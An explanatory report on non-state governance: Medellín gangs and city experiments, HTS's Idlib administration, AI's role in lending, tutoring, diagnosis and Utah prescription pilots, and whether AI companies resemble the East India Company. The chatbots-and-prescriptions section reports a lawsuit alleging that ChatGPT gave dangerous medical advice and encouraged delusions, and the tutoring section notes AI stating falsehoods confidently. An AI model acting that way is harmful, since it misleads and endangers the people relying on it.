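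Blattman and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups and in 2019 surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. They asked respondents how often the state and the local criminal group, or combo, dealt with 17 common problems, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The state averaged 0.41 and the combos 0.34, but in 31% of neighbourhoods the combo was more responsive. Only 46% of respondents agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo.

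The researchers studied how gangs respond to the state by using a change in Medellín's internal borders. In 1987 the city council divided six districts into 16, each with its own police and offices for settling disputes. Two neighbouring blocks that had shared a police station could now belong to stations at very different distances. The city then expanded its security forces, from 1.4 police officers per thousand people in 1983 to 3.6 in 2017, so one of the two blocks was closer to the added officers. The researchers compared about 570 pairs of neighbouring blocks, all within 300 metres of a new border.

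Gangs governed more on the blocks closer to the state's offices, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply filled gaps left by the state. On a block 400 metres closer, the typical difference, the combo's score was about 24% higher. The state's score was about 11% higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

Gang leaders explained that a quiet street gives the police less reason to visit, and that police visits frighten off drug buyers and lead to arrests. One member, whose gang had its headquarters opposite a police station, said that "if nothing bad happens, the police don't squeeze us and let us work". Keeping order therefore protects the drug business, and this matters most to the gang where the police are close.

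Blattman and colleagues turned this into a model of two competing suppliers of order. For each extra unit of order that the state supplies, the gang changes its own supply by

(λπ − γ) / (2β − δπ)

Here π is the drug profit at stake, γ measures how readily residents replace the gang's services with the state's, and λ measures how much a stronger state presence increases the protection the gang gets from governing. In the denominator, β measures how quickly the price of protection falls as the gang supplies more, and δ measures how the benefit of governing to the drug business changes as the gang governs more. The denominator is normally positive, so the direction of the response depends on the numerator. For example, if γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, a gang will govern less when the state moves closer if its drug profits are below 5, and more if they are above 5.

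The survey results fit the model. Gangs responded most strongly in places likely to become profitable drug markets, such as those near wealthy neighbourhoods, and hardly at all in the least promising places. In rich neighbourhoods the state is so well established that a gang has little to gain by competing with it.

Nobody recorded what gangs did on each block before 1987, which leaves an important gap in the study. If gangs were already more active on some sides of the future borders, the comparison would be misleading. The researchers think this unlikely, because gangs began governing on a large scale only in the 2000s, and the paired blocks were similar in 15 of the 17 other characteristics they checked.

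The survey results contradict gang leaders' further belief that governing made residents loyal. On average, residents of the closer blocks did not trust the combo more or think it fairer. Residents near the likely drug markets thought worse of it, even though it was doing more for them. They may have resented the drug dealing while still valuing the gang's help with thieves.

Medellín may be typical of Latin American cities, since a survey of 18 countries also found more gang rule where the state was more present. Rural rebels seem to behave differently. Blattman and colleagues cite evidence that state services and military action together tend to drive insurgents out of villages, perhaps because rural insurgents depend less on businesses tied to one place, such as street drug dealing.

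### Sixtyfold more staff, and few people noticed

Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2026), who also ran the border study of three decades of policing, tested what a city can achieve without the police in *State-Building in the City*. They worked with the mayor's office to choose 80 small areas, each with 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They then matched the areas in pairs and randomly picked one of each pair to receive far more attention from the city for 20 months, from April 2018.

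Each of the 40 chosen areas got a full-time city worker, who organised meetings, helped settle disputes and passed complaints to the right department. Each worker covered about nine blocks, instead of the usual 540 or so. The city also held street festivals where officials explained their services, and set up a task force to deal with problems such as uncollected rubbish.

On average, the programme had almost no effect. Residents barely noticed the extra activity, and they did not trust the state more or think it better at keeping order. The small budget may be one reason. The city spent about $27,500 per area, or $9 to $28 per resident over the whole period. It was already spending more than $50 per resident on security every year.

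The effects differed between areas, and the pattern was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Where the state was already relatively strong, its legitimacy in residents' eyes rose by about 10%, reported crime fell by about 40% and emergency calls about disorder fell by about 45%. Where gangs had been relatively strong, nothing improved and opinions of the state may have worsened.

The most likely explanation is that the city broke more of its promises in the gang-dominated areas. Workers there reported such failures twice as often as workers elsewhere. One worker gathered more than 60 residents to meet officials, but no official came. Blattman and colleagues warn that this part of the result comes from splitting a small sample in two. It also held under only two of their three other measures of how strong the state had been.

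The gangs did not respond either. Two-thirds of the city workers reported no interference, and most of the others said gang members only watched. Gang members told the researchers they worried most about the police, who could seize their drugs. This fits the border study, in which the closer offices included police stations.

Neither study tests the club model directly, because both measured residents' opinions rather than whether gang members defected. But the experiment shows a practical difficulty with the model's advice. In the formula, O rises when the government opens a clinic or a school, but only if people actually receive the service. In Medellín, the city announced better services and often failed to deliver them in the places that most needed them.

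### From Idlib to Damascus

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) is a rare example of a quasi-state organisation that took over a state. It was an Islamist armed group that grew out of al-Qaeda's former branch in Syria. From 2017 it dominated the north-western province of Idlib, and it created the Salvation Government to administer the province, with ministries that included justice, health and education. HTS's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, used the name Abu Mohammad al-Jawlani at the time.

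These services did not win everyone over. Foreign aid paid for much of Idlib's healthcare, so HTS could not take all the credit for it. In 2024 crowds in the province protested for months about torture in HTS prisons and about taxes, and demanded that al-Sharaa step down.

HTS won the country by force. Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024, 11 days into an HTS-led offensive, according to the Rojava Information Center's *From Idlib to Damascus* (2025). His army had lost much of its outside help because Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah.

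The Idlib administration was more useful to HTS once the fighting stopped, because HTS already had people who had run ministries. The European Union's asylum agency, EUAA (2025), reports that the caretaker government in Damascus consisted mainly of former Salvation Government officials. Al-Sharaa called this a temporary measure to keep the country stable and restore essential services. According to an analysis on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian news site, many Syrians and foreign observers complained that he had chosen the government too narrowly from his closest allies. He appointed a new cabinet in March 2025.

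The Salvation Government's service bodies thus became part of the state when its ministers took over the national ministries. HTS formally dissolved in January 2025, along with dozens of other armed groups that pledged to join a new national army. But EUAA's *Syrian transitional government security forces* describes this army as former rebel militias under new names, with al-Sharaa and former HTS members in charge. In May the interior ministry announced that it would merge the police and public security bodies into a single force, according to Roj's *Syrian Interim Government Announces Structural Overhaul of Interior Ministry*.

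The Washington Institute's *Syria's New Government Appointments* finds much continuity in later senior appointments too. Their timing also matches HTS's practice in Idlib, where it reshuffled officials every year. The institute argues that HTS's years in Idlib now look more like a deliberate effort to train the staff of a future state than like wartime improvisation. Hindsight may exaggerate the planning, since the same ministries would look improvised if Assad's army had held. The training was useful either way, but it taught officials to run a province where nobody could vote their leader out. EUAA's *State structure and governance* reports that Syria's transitional constitution gives al-Sharaa, now president, strong powers and no prime minister, and that national elections may not take place until 2030.

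## How well can AI deliver credit, schooling and healthcare?

AI could do some of the work of Hezbollah's clerks, teachers and doctors, but how much depends on the service. A computer can approve a small loan without human involvement, but an AI tutor can't look after a child while her parents work, and a diagnosis helps a patient only if someone can supply the treatment.

### Lending to people without bank records

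A bank usually judges applicants by their payslips, property and past loans. Many people in poorer countries have none of these but have a phone, so lenders judge them by their calls, airtime purchases and mobile-money transfers. Some loan apps also read the text messages that confirm payments.

The lender looks at earlier customers and works out which patterns in their phone data went with default. One common method, logistic regression, estimates an applicant's probability of default as

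p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as how many days a month they run out of phone credit, and each b is a weight estimated from past loans. The lender approves anyone whose p is below a chosen limit, often within minutes.

The share of defaults a lender can absorb depends on the interest rate. Suppose it makes 100 one-month loans of $15 at 15% interest. If 13 borrowers repay nothing, the other 87 repay $17.25 each, or about $1,501, which barely covers the $1,500 lent. At 2% interest, two defaulters would wipe out the profit. A lender that charges high interest can therefore manage with a crude credit score, because the interest from reliable customers covers the losses from defaulters.

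Lenders see repayments only from people they approved. If a lender wrongly rejects market traders, it never finds out that they would have repaid unless it approves some of them at random.

People who leave little data are also at a disadvantage. A woman who shares her husband's phone may look like a bad risk, or may have no record at all. A model can disadvantage an ethnic group without using ethnicity, because a person's location and contacts often reveal it. More powerful models don't necessarily help. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) used data on American mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain when machine learning replaced older ways of predicting default.

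Lenders were scoring customers from phone records long before AI agents existed. M-Shwari, a loan service from the Kenyan phone company Safaricom, has done so since 2012. An AI agent could also talk to the applicant. It could ask a shopkeeper for a photograph of her sales book, explain the loan in her own language and agree a new repayment date if she fell behind. This might make larger loans possible, but the main trials of mobile lending took place before such agents existed, so they did not test it.

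### Repayment without collateral

Al-Qard al-Hassan holds its borrowers' gold as collateral, but a phone lender usually has no collateral and relies on people wanting to borrow again. It starts by lending a few dollars and raises the limit after each repayment. Someone who owes $17 and expects a $50 loan next month has a good incentive to repay. That incentive is weaker for someone who already owes the most the lender will ever offer, which is one reason these loans stay small.

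Some lenders take what they are owed from a borrower's mobile-money account as soon as money arrives, and many report defaulters to a credit bureau. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* cites a report that Kenya's credit bureaus had negative listings for 3.2 million people by 2020. A listing for a missed payment of a few dollars can shut someone out of other loans. Some app-based lenders have also copied borrowers' contact lists and phoned relatives to shame the borrowers into paying. An AI agent could make thousands of these calls a day. An armed group would need a credit bureau less, since gangs like those in Medellín already collect debts in person.

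### What phone loans did for borrowers

Digital credit has its clearest effect on access. Robinson, Park and Blumenstock (2022) found in *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* that far more people take up digital loans than traditional microcredit.

Economists worked with a Nigerian company that lends through a smartphone app to test how its loans affected borrowers. According to J-PAL's *Welfare Impacts of Micro-Loans in Nigeria*, the loans lasted 28 days and cost 15 to 22% a month. The 1,618 applicants in the trial were mostly men and averaged about 30 years old, and most had finished secondary school or university. Their first loans averaged about $15. At those rates, borrowing $15 for a year would cost $27 to $40 in interest.

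*Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that randomly approved some people whom the lender would otherwise have rejected. Three months later, their subjective well-being was substantially higher than that of people without the loan. Offering people a larger loan made no difference. An earlier version of the study, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Folajimi-Senjobi, Mauro and Nair, 2022), ruled out large short-term increases or decreases in income or spending. Borrowers apparently felt better off without becoming measurably richer, perhaps because a well-timed $15 loan may spare someone a very bad week but make little difference to their annual income.

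Other studies also found modest effects. A review on the economics site VoxEU covers three rigorous evaluations, including one of M-Shwari. One found that households coped better with risk, another found modest gains in how people rated their finances, and none found substantial harm. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* notes that the average loan was under $3 in half of the studies, which may limit any effect. Average effects can also hide serious losses for a minority, such as people listed by a credit bureau over small debts.

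VoxEU reports that borrowers in Malawi did not know the terms of their loans and regularly paid late fees. An AI agent could explain the terms well, but a lender that profits from late fees has little reason to let it do so.

Al-Qard al-Hassan's loans were far larger, averaging about $2,600. Phone data have made it possible to lend very small sums without staff. An organisation lending thousands of dollars would still need a lot of capital, and it would need gold, guarantors, courts or threats to get the money back.

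### AI tutors in Nigeria and Britain

In Edo State, Nigeria, the World Bank ran a randomised trial in which public school pupils in their first year of senior secondary stayed after class for six weeks to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, the World Bank's paper on the trial, reports that the pupils who took part scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a test of English, AI and digital skills. In English, the programme's main subject, the gain was 0.23 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about 41st place.

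BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported the result as 1.5 to 2 years of regular schooling in six weeks. If that conversion uses the overall gain of 0.31 standard deviations, a normal school year must add only about 0.15 to 0.2. The figure is therefore large partly because pupils learn little in a normal year. By the same conversion, the gain in English alone would be worth 1.1 to 1.5 years.

According to ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, teachers began each chatbot session with a suggested prompt, guided the pupils as they worked and led a short discussion at the end. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of a chatbot, a teacher and extra lessons. The same teachers might have achieved part of the gain with a textbook.

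A British trial used a more demanding comparison, because every pupil had a tutor. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi report testing their own product on 165 pupils at five secondary schools. Some pupils chatted with a human maths tutor. For others, Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages, and a human tutor checked them and could rewrite them before sending. On the next topic, pupils with the AI-drafted messages solved 66.2% of new problems, compared with 60.7% for pupils with a human tutor alone.

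The result suggests that AI can write explanations at least as good as a tutor's, though the trial was small and the companies called it exploratory. A tutor still read every message, so the trial doesn't show that a school can do without tutors. The arrangement saves time because reading a message is faster than writing one.

### Learning and getting the right answer

In the largest of the newer trials, instructors at 19 universities designed AI tools for their own courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compares how results changed in classes with and without the tools. Learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in classes with the tools. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be trivial or very large.

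The trial mostly used supervised pen-and-paper exams, in which students could not consult a chatbot. This matters because AI can improve pupils' homework while they learn less. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave secondary pupils in Turkey access to GPT-4 for maths practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of simply giving the answer, largely avoided this harm.

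A six-week gain may also fade. To find out, researchers would have to retest the same pupils months later, preferably without the tutor. The evidence from ordinary schools is thin in other ways too. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), an independent randomised evaluation of a tutor called Medly, describes research on AI systems built for a particular school science curriculum as comparatively sparse. It compares Medly with pupils' own revision for GCSEs, the exams pupils in England usually take at 16, because that is what many would otherwise do.

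AI tutors can also state false information confidently, and a pupil who is new to a subject is less likely to notice. In the Google trial, a human tutor could correct such mistakes before the pupil saw them, but a child using a chatbot alone at home has no one to do this.

### What a school does besides teaching

A school looks after children for much of the day so that their parents can work. Teachers notice bruises and hunger, and make reluctant pupils try. The Nigerian pupils had a room, computers and a teacher, but an AI tutor on a phone helps only children who choose to open it. Families without electricity or a spare phone can't use it at all.

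Schooling also leads to certificates, which employers and universities accept because they trust the exams behind them. In many countries the government sets those exams. AI can now write a competent essay on almost any school subject, so unsupervised coursework proves much less about what a student knows, and exam halls and invigilators have become more important. A church or political movement could teach thousands of children with AI tutors, but it would still have to enter them for the state's exams or persuade employers to accept its own certificates.

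This gives the government some control over a parallel provider's curriculum, but not over everything the children learn. A movement can prepare pupils for the state's maths exam and still teach them its own version of history.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published Microsoft's test of its own diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to run several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors and challenge one another's conclusions. It starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diseases as it receives answers and results.

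*Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI diagnosis tool was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for general doctors with reference materials and about 22% for those without. The "four times" claim therefore depends on the comparison with doctors who could not look anything up. The tool was 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with reference materials. On 325 cases of patients admitted to hospital from an emergency department, the tool scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%.

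AI already led doctors sixteen months earlier, when *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced a score of up to 85% on the journal's cases. The emergency cases add more useful evidence, because the rare diseases written up in medical journals are a poor sample of what most doctors see.

Even the emergency cases leave out much of medicine. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that the set includes only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and excludes those who went straight to intensive care. All the exchanges were in writing. If the AI asked for a test the real patient never had, the software running the simulation could make up a plausible result. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so the answers researchers use for marking can be wrong.

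Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used records of real emergency patients. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston found that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). In one case the model correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained their symptoms. The hospital had already treated these patients, so the study tested the model's judgement and not its effect on their health. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to its system directly.

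### Patients in Nairobi

A trial in Kenya has measured what happened to patients when clinicians used an AI assistant. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.9. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinical officers an assistant called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It reads the notes as the clinician types them and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possibly serious mistake. The clinician decides what to do about it.

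Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool themselves. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without it across 39,849 visits. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex, a news site on international development.

A separate team then ran a randomised trial funded by the Gates Foundation. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant between April and July 2025. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two members of the trial team hold stock options in Penda.

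The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinician had AI and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinician did not.

The simple percentages are slightly misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI and only 24 saw one without. After allowing for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

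The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious, since most people who visit a primary clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths. Two weeks is also too short to show benefits such as those of finding high blood pressure early. The result makes a large short-term benefit unlikely at clinics like Penda's, which already audit their work carefully, but a small one is still possible.

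Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the written diagnosis, notes and treatment plan higher when the clinician had AI. Patients were no more satisfied, and the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without AI.

Doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from the software that came with a red alert. They judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of these cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. The reviewers thought the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the main problem was probably that clinicians followed good advice only partly or not at all. Requiring them to follow the advice might help more patients, but they would then have to follow the bad advice too.

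Model fees for AI Consult were about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Neither figure includes the cost of the electronic records system. Any clinic that already has computers, trained staff and an internet connection could probably afford AI Consult.

One case at Penda illustrates that a clinic with AI still needs staff to examine patients, and access to specialists, medicine and sometimes surgery. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope when she examined a baby. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and prescribed drugs, and the child may need surgery.

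The trial also tested AI only as an assistant to trained clinicians, so it can't show what would happen if an organisation with no clinicians gave patients the same model and let them describe their own symptoms.

### Chatbots and prescriptions

Many people already ask chatbots about their symptoms without consulting a clinician. Tech Policy Press reports that eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. Nobody can tell from complaints alone how often such harm occurs, because people who got good advice have no reason to sue.

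Utah is testing AI medicine under supervision. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for one company for a limited time. The first medical pilot was with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions. It checks a patient's identity and prescription history, asks about side effects and other changes, and recommends whether to renew. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) reported that the service covered 190 common drugs and cost $4 per renewal. The software is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew drugs such as strong painkillers.

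Doctors objected to Utah's prescription-renewal pilot. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* quotes Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, who points out that a patient asking for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to judge whether the drug caused it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It later removed two drugs from the pilot's list and tightened the conditions for reducing supervision. Doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can move to the next stage.

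The pilot's early results were less impressive than the company's own. Doctronic had told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of the pilot's cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, that means about 65 recommended renewals that a doctor would not have approved as they stood. In the other 28% of cases, the AI did not recommend renewal without more information, and doctors thought this too cautious about three times in ten. The two tests involved different tasks, and a disagreement is not necessarily an error by the AI, but a 91% agreement rate is a good reason to keep doctors reviewing its recommendations.

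Since 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, has used AI to issue first prescriptions for mild and moderate acne. The patient photographs her face and answers questions about her health, and the software chooses from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) puts the price at about $5 a month for the app, plus about $50 a month if she needs a custom-mixed medicine. A visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but this is again a company's account of its own product.

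Supervision decreases in stages. Doctors approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends the prescription and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a company can apply for lighter supervision only if doctors agree with its AI at least 95% of the time and the AI never misses a condition that should have stopped the prescription, such as pregnancy. The pilot would return to full review by doctors if a patient were seriously injured.

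These stages should catch common mistakes but could miss rare ones. If doctors reviewed 500 prescriptions and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about six in 1,000. Suppose the rate is one in 1,000 and the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month. A doctor who checks a random 100 of them would see a dangerous one only about one month in ten. This is tolerable for acne cream, which seldom does worse than dry or irritate the skin, but not for a blood thinner.

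Nolla also needed Utah to set aside its usual rule that only doctors and certain other clinicians may prescribe. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists the laws that the state agreed not to enforce against two other companies, including parts of its medical, pharmacy and telehealth acts. But Utah can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might count as a medical device that needs federal approval.

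An armed group could ignore such laws and let an AI write any prescription. In Utah, by contrast, a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription, the company must carry malpractice insurance, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

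## Could AI companies come to act like states?

A company begins to resemble a state when it rules people and no government can readily stop it. Writers on AI usually cite the precedent of the English East India Company, a trading firm that came to govern much of India. The companies that use AI to prescribe in Utah are not at risk of becoming governments, because Utah can end its agreements with them at any time.

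### How a trading company came to govern Bengal

Elizabeth I gave the East India Company its charter in 1600, with a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, uses the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders to trace how the Company's powers grew. The charter let it make laws and punish offenders. By 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint coins. The Crown granted these powers because it wanted the trade but did not want to pay for forts and fleets in Asia.

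The East India Company's directors wanted people to tax long before they had any. In 1689 they told their council in Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India". Their chance came in 1757, when the Company's troops beat the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It used the taxes to pay soldiers, who won it more land to tax. Robert Clive, who had commanded at Plassey, told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had an army of 50,000 men. The army eventually grew to about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, according to a Bloomberg column by Mukunda that compares the Company with AI firms.

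Crops failed in Bengal in 1768 and 1769, and a famine followed. The East India Company gave little relief and raised the land tax by 10%. Famine Tales' *Chhiattor-er Monnontor* reports that the Company collected more revenue in the famine year of 1770–71 than in the year before. Estimates of the death toll range from about one million to ten million, and the highest are doubtful because nobody had counted the population. The Company's directors answered to shareholders in London, and the people who paid the tax had no way to remove them.

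Britain took control slowly. After the Company ran into a financial crisis in 1772, the government lent it money, and in return the Company recognised the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. In 1784 Parliament set up a board of six government appointees to direct the Company's policies. UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* recounts that Parliament then cut back the Company's trading rights each time it renewed the charter, and abolished the last monopoly in 1833. The Crown took the Company's territory and army only in 1858, after the Company had put down an Indian uprising with great brutality.

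The takeover came 85 years after the first serious intervention. One reason it took so long was the Company's influence in Parliament. Mukunda says that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of MPs held its shares or took its money, and Common Dreams quotes a historian who estimates that about 40% of MPs were shareholders. Another reason was distance, because a letter to India and its reply took ten months, long enough for officials there to start a war and make peace. The act of 1784 forbade schemes of conquest, but the governor-general, Warren Hastings, went on authorising wars.

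The Company could also play one sovereign off against another. Srivastava shows that the directors told their staff to obtain Mughal grants in the Company's name rather than England's, so the Company could deny the English government any authority in Asia. In 1767, the Company agreed to pay Parliament £400,000 a year in place of any claim on Bengal's revenue.

The East India Company governed a distant country whose own empire was breaking up, and it was backed by a strong British state that took a share of the proceeds. It never governed Britain. Its history is therefore better evidence of what a company might do abroad than of whether one could overpower the government at home.

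### What AI companies have and lack

No AI company has an army. Mukunda suggests that drones might make soldiers unnecessary, and points out that OpenAI works with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against enemy drones. But supplying a weapon does not give a company command of it, and an American general who uses OpenAI's software still takes orders from the president.

AI companies also cannot tax people. A ChatGPT subscriber who thinks the price is too high can cancel, whereas a farmer in Bengal who refused to pay tax could lose his land. Even a large revenue is a poor basis for ruling customers who can stop paying. A company with no serious competitor could charge something closer to a tax, but in 2026 at least three American developers sell models of roughly similar ability.

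Distance is a more difficult case. Police can reach AI companies' headquarters and many of their data centres within minutes, and a government can cut off the electricity that the data centres need. But officials can still be far from understanding the technology. Singh and Reuel (2025) note in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that OpenAI would not disclose the size, training data or training method of its GPT-4 model. An inspector inside the building may still have no idea what the model will do. That gives a company some of the freedom that ten months at sea gave Hastings, but a government can remove much of it by hiring experts and demanding the records.

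AI companies try to influence legislators. According to Mukunda, AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one Democratic primary in New York in 2026, with different companies and executives backing different candidates. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda thinks the spending may have worked anyway, because every American politician now knows the risk of opposing the industry. This is plausible, but banks and oil companies have long used their wealth to influence politicians without becoming states.

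*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that AI laboratories are repeating the East India Company's path from trade to government because countries come to rely on systems that they can't inspect, copy or refuse. Reliance gives a supplier bargaining power, but the Company came to rule Bengal by winning a battle and then collecting the taxes, not because Bengal relied on its goods. No AI company has done anything comparable.

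### Do technology companies already exercise sovereignty?

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in 2021 that a few technology companies had become powers in their own right, creating what he called a "technopolar" world. These companies own the satellites, data centres and security software that governments need, and make decisions about them that presidents and defence ministers used to make. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer writes that AI increases their lead because only a handful of companies have the data, computing power and talent to build it, and no government can move fast enough to restrain them.

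Bremmer revised part of this view in 2025, writing that states had fought back with export bans and industrial policy, and that the new danger was a fusion of state and corporate power. His main example was Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help elect Donald Trump and then received sweeping authority over the federal workforce. That authority came from the president and depended on his support, and Musk left the role within months.

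Some companies have exercised sovereignty if it means deciding an outcome that matters to a whole country, but none has if it means holding the sole right to authorise force in a territory. The political scientist Susana Coroado distinguishes between the two in *Leviathan vs Goliath* (2023), which Singh and Reuel quote. She doubts that technology companies will replace states, because companies with economic power do not necessarily seek to replace political power and may not be able to. She adds that their wealth may still let them "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore" political power. A company that can do that has little reason to run a police force.

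Singh and Reuel sort the dealings between companies and states into four relations, and the same company and state can be in several of them at once. They object to treating these dealings as a contest.

In the first case, a company strengthens a state. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek now run in hundreds of products and government services in China, and they avoid subjects the Communist Party wants citizens to avoid. In the second, a state strengthens a company. The Trump administration repealed its predecessor's rules on AI safety when it took office, and it has promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres by 2029.

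States can also weaken companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms explain their moderation decisions and submit to outside audits, with fines of up to 6% of annual turnover for violations. Singh and Reuel cite foreign interference in elections as an example of companies weakening states. In 2024 a Moscow organisation used generative AI to produce false stories for American voters and spread them through websites that imitated news outlets.

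That last example is weaker than the others. A Russian organisation used commercial tools against the United States, so it shows one state using a company's product to weaken another. Singh and Reuel concede that they can't tell whether companies in such cases intend the harm. They also have no measure of power, so their framework can be used to classify an event but not to determine who gained from it. The framework is most useful for a point they make in passing, which is that a service that strengthens a government may later leave it dependent. Sharma and Monalisa make this their main argument in a November 2026 article in the *Indian Express*. They say that public authority increasingly works through systems built by technology companies, though the companies are not replacing the state.

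### Who can switch the service off

Dependence is easiest to judge by asking who can stop the service and what the government could do the next morning.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Musk's company SpaceX sent terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, within days. The terminals kept the government and army connected. Months later Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that its sea drones could attack the Russian fleet, and he refused because he feared escalation. Ukraine's government could only ask for coverage, because SpaceX can turn Starlink off over any area it chooses and Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to.

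The American government was in a much better position. It licenses SpaceX's launches and is one of its biggest customers, and in 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink services in Ukraine. Bremmer writes that even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind about Crimea. But Musk has since said that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn the service on, and that he never received one. If that is true, he was free to refuse partly because his own government did not order him to act.

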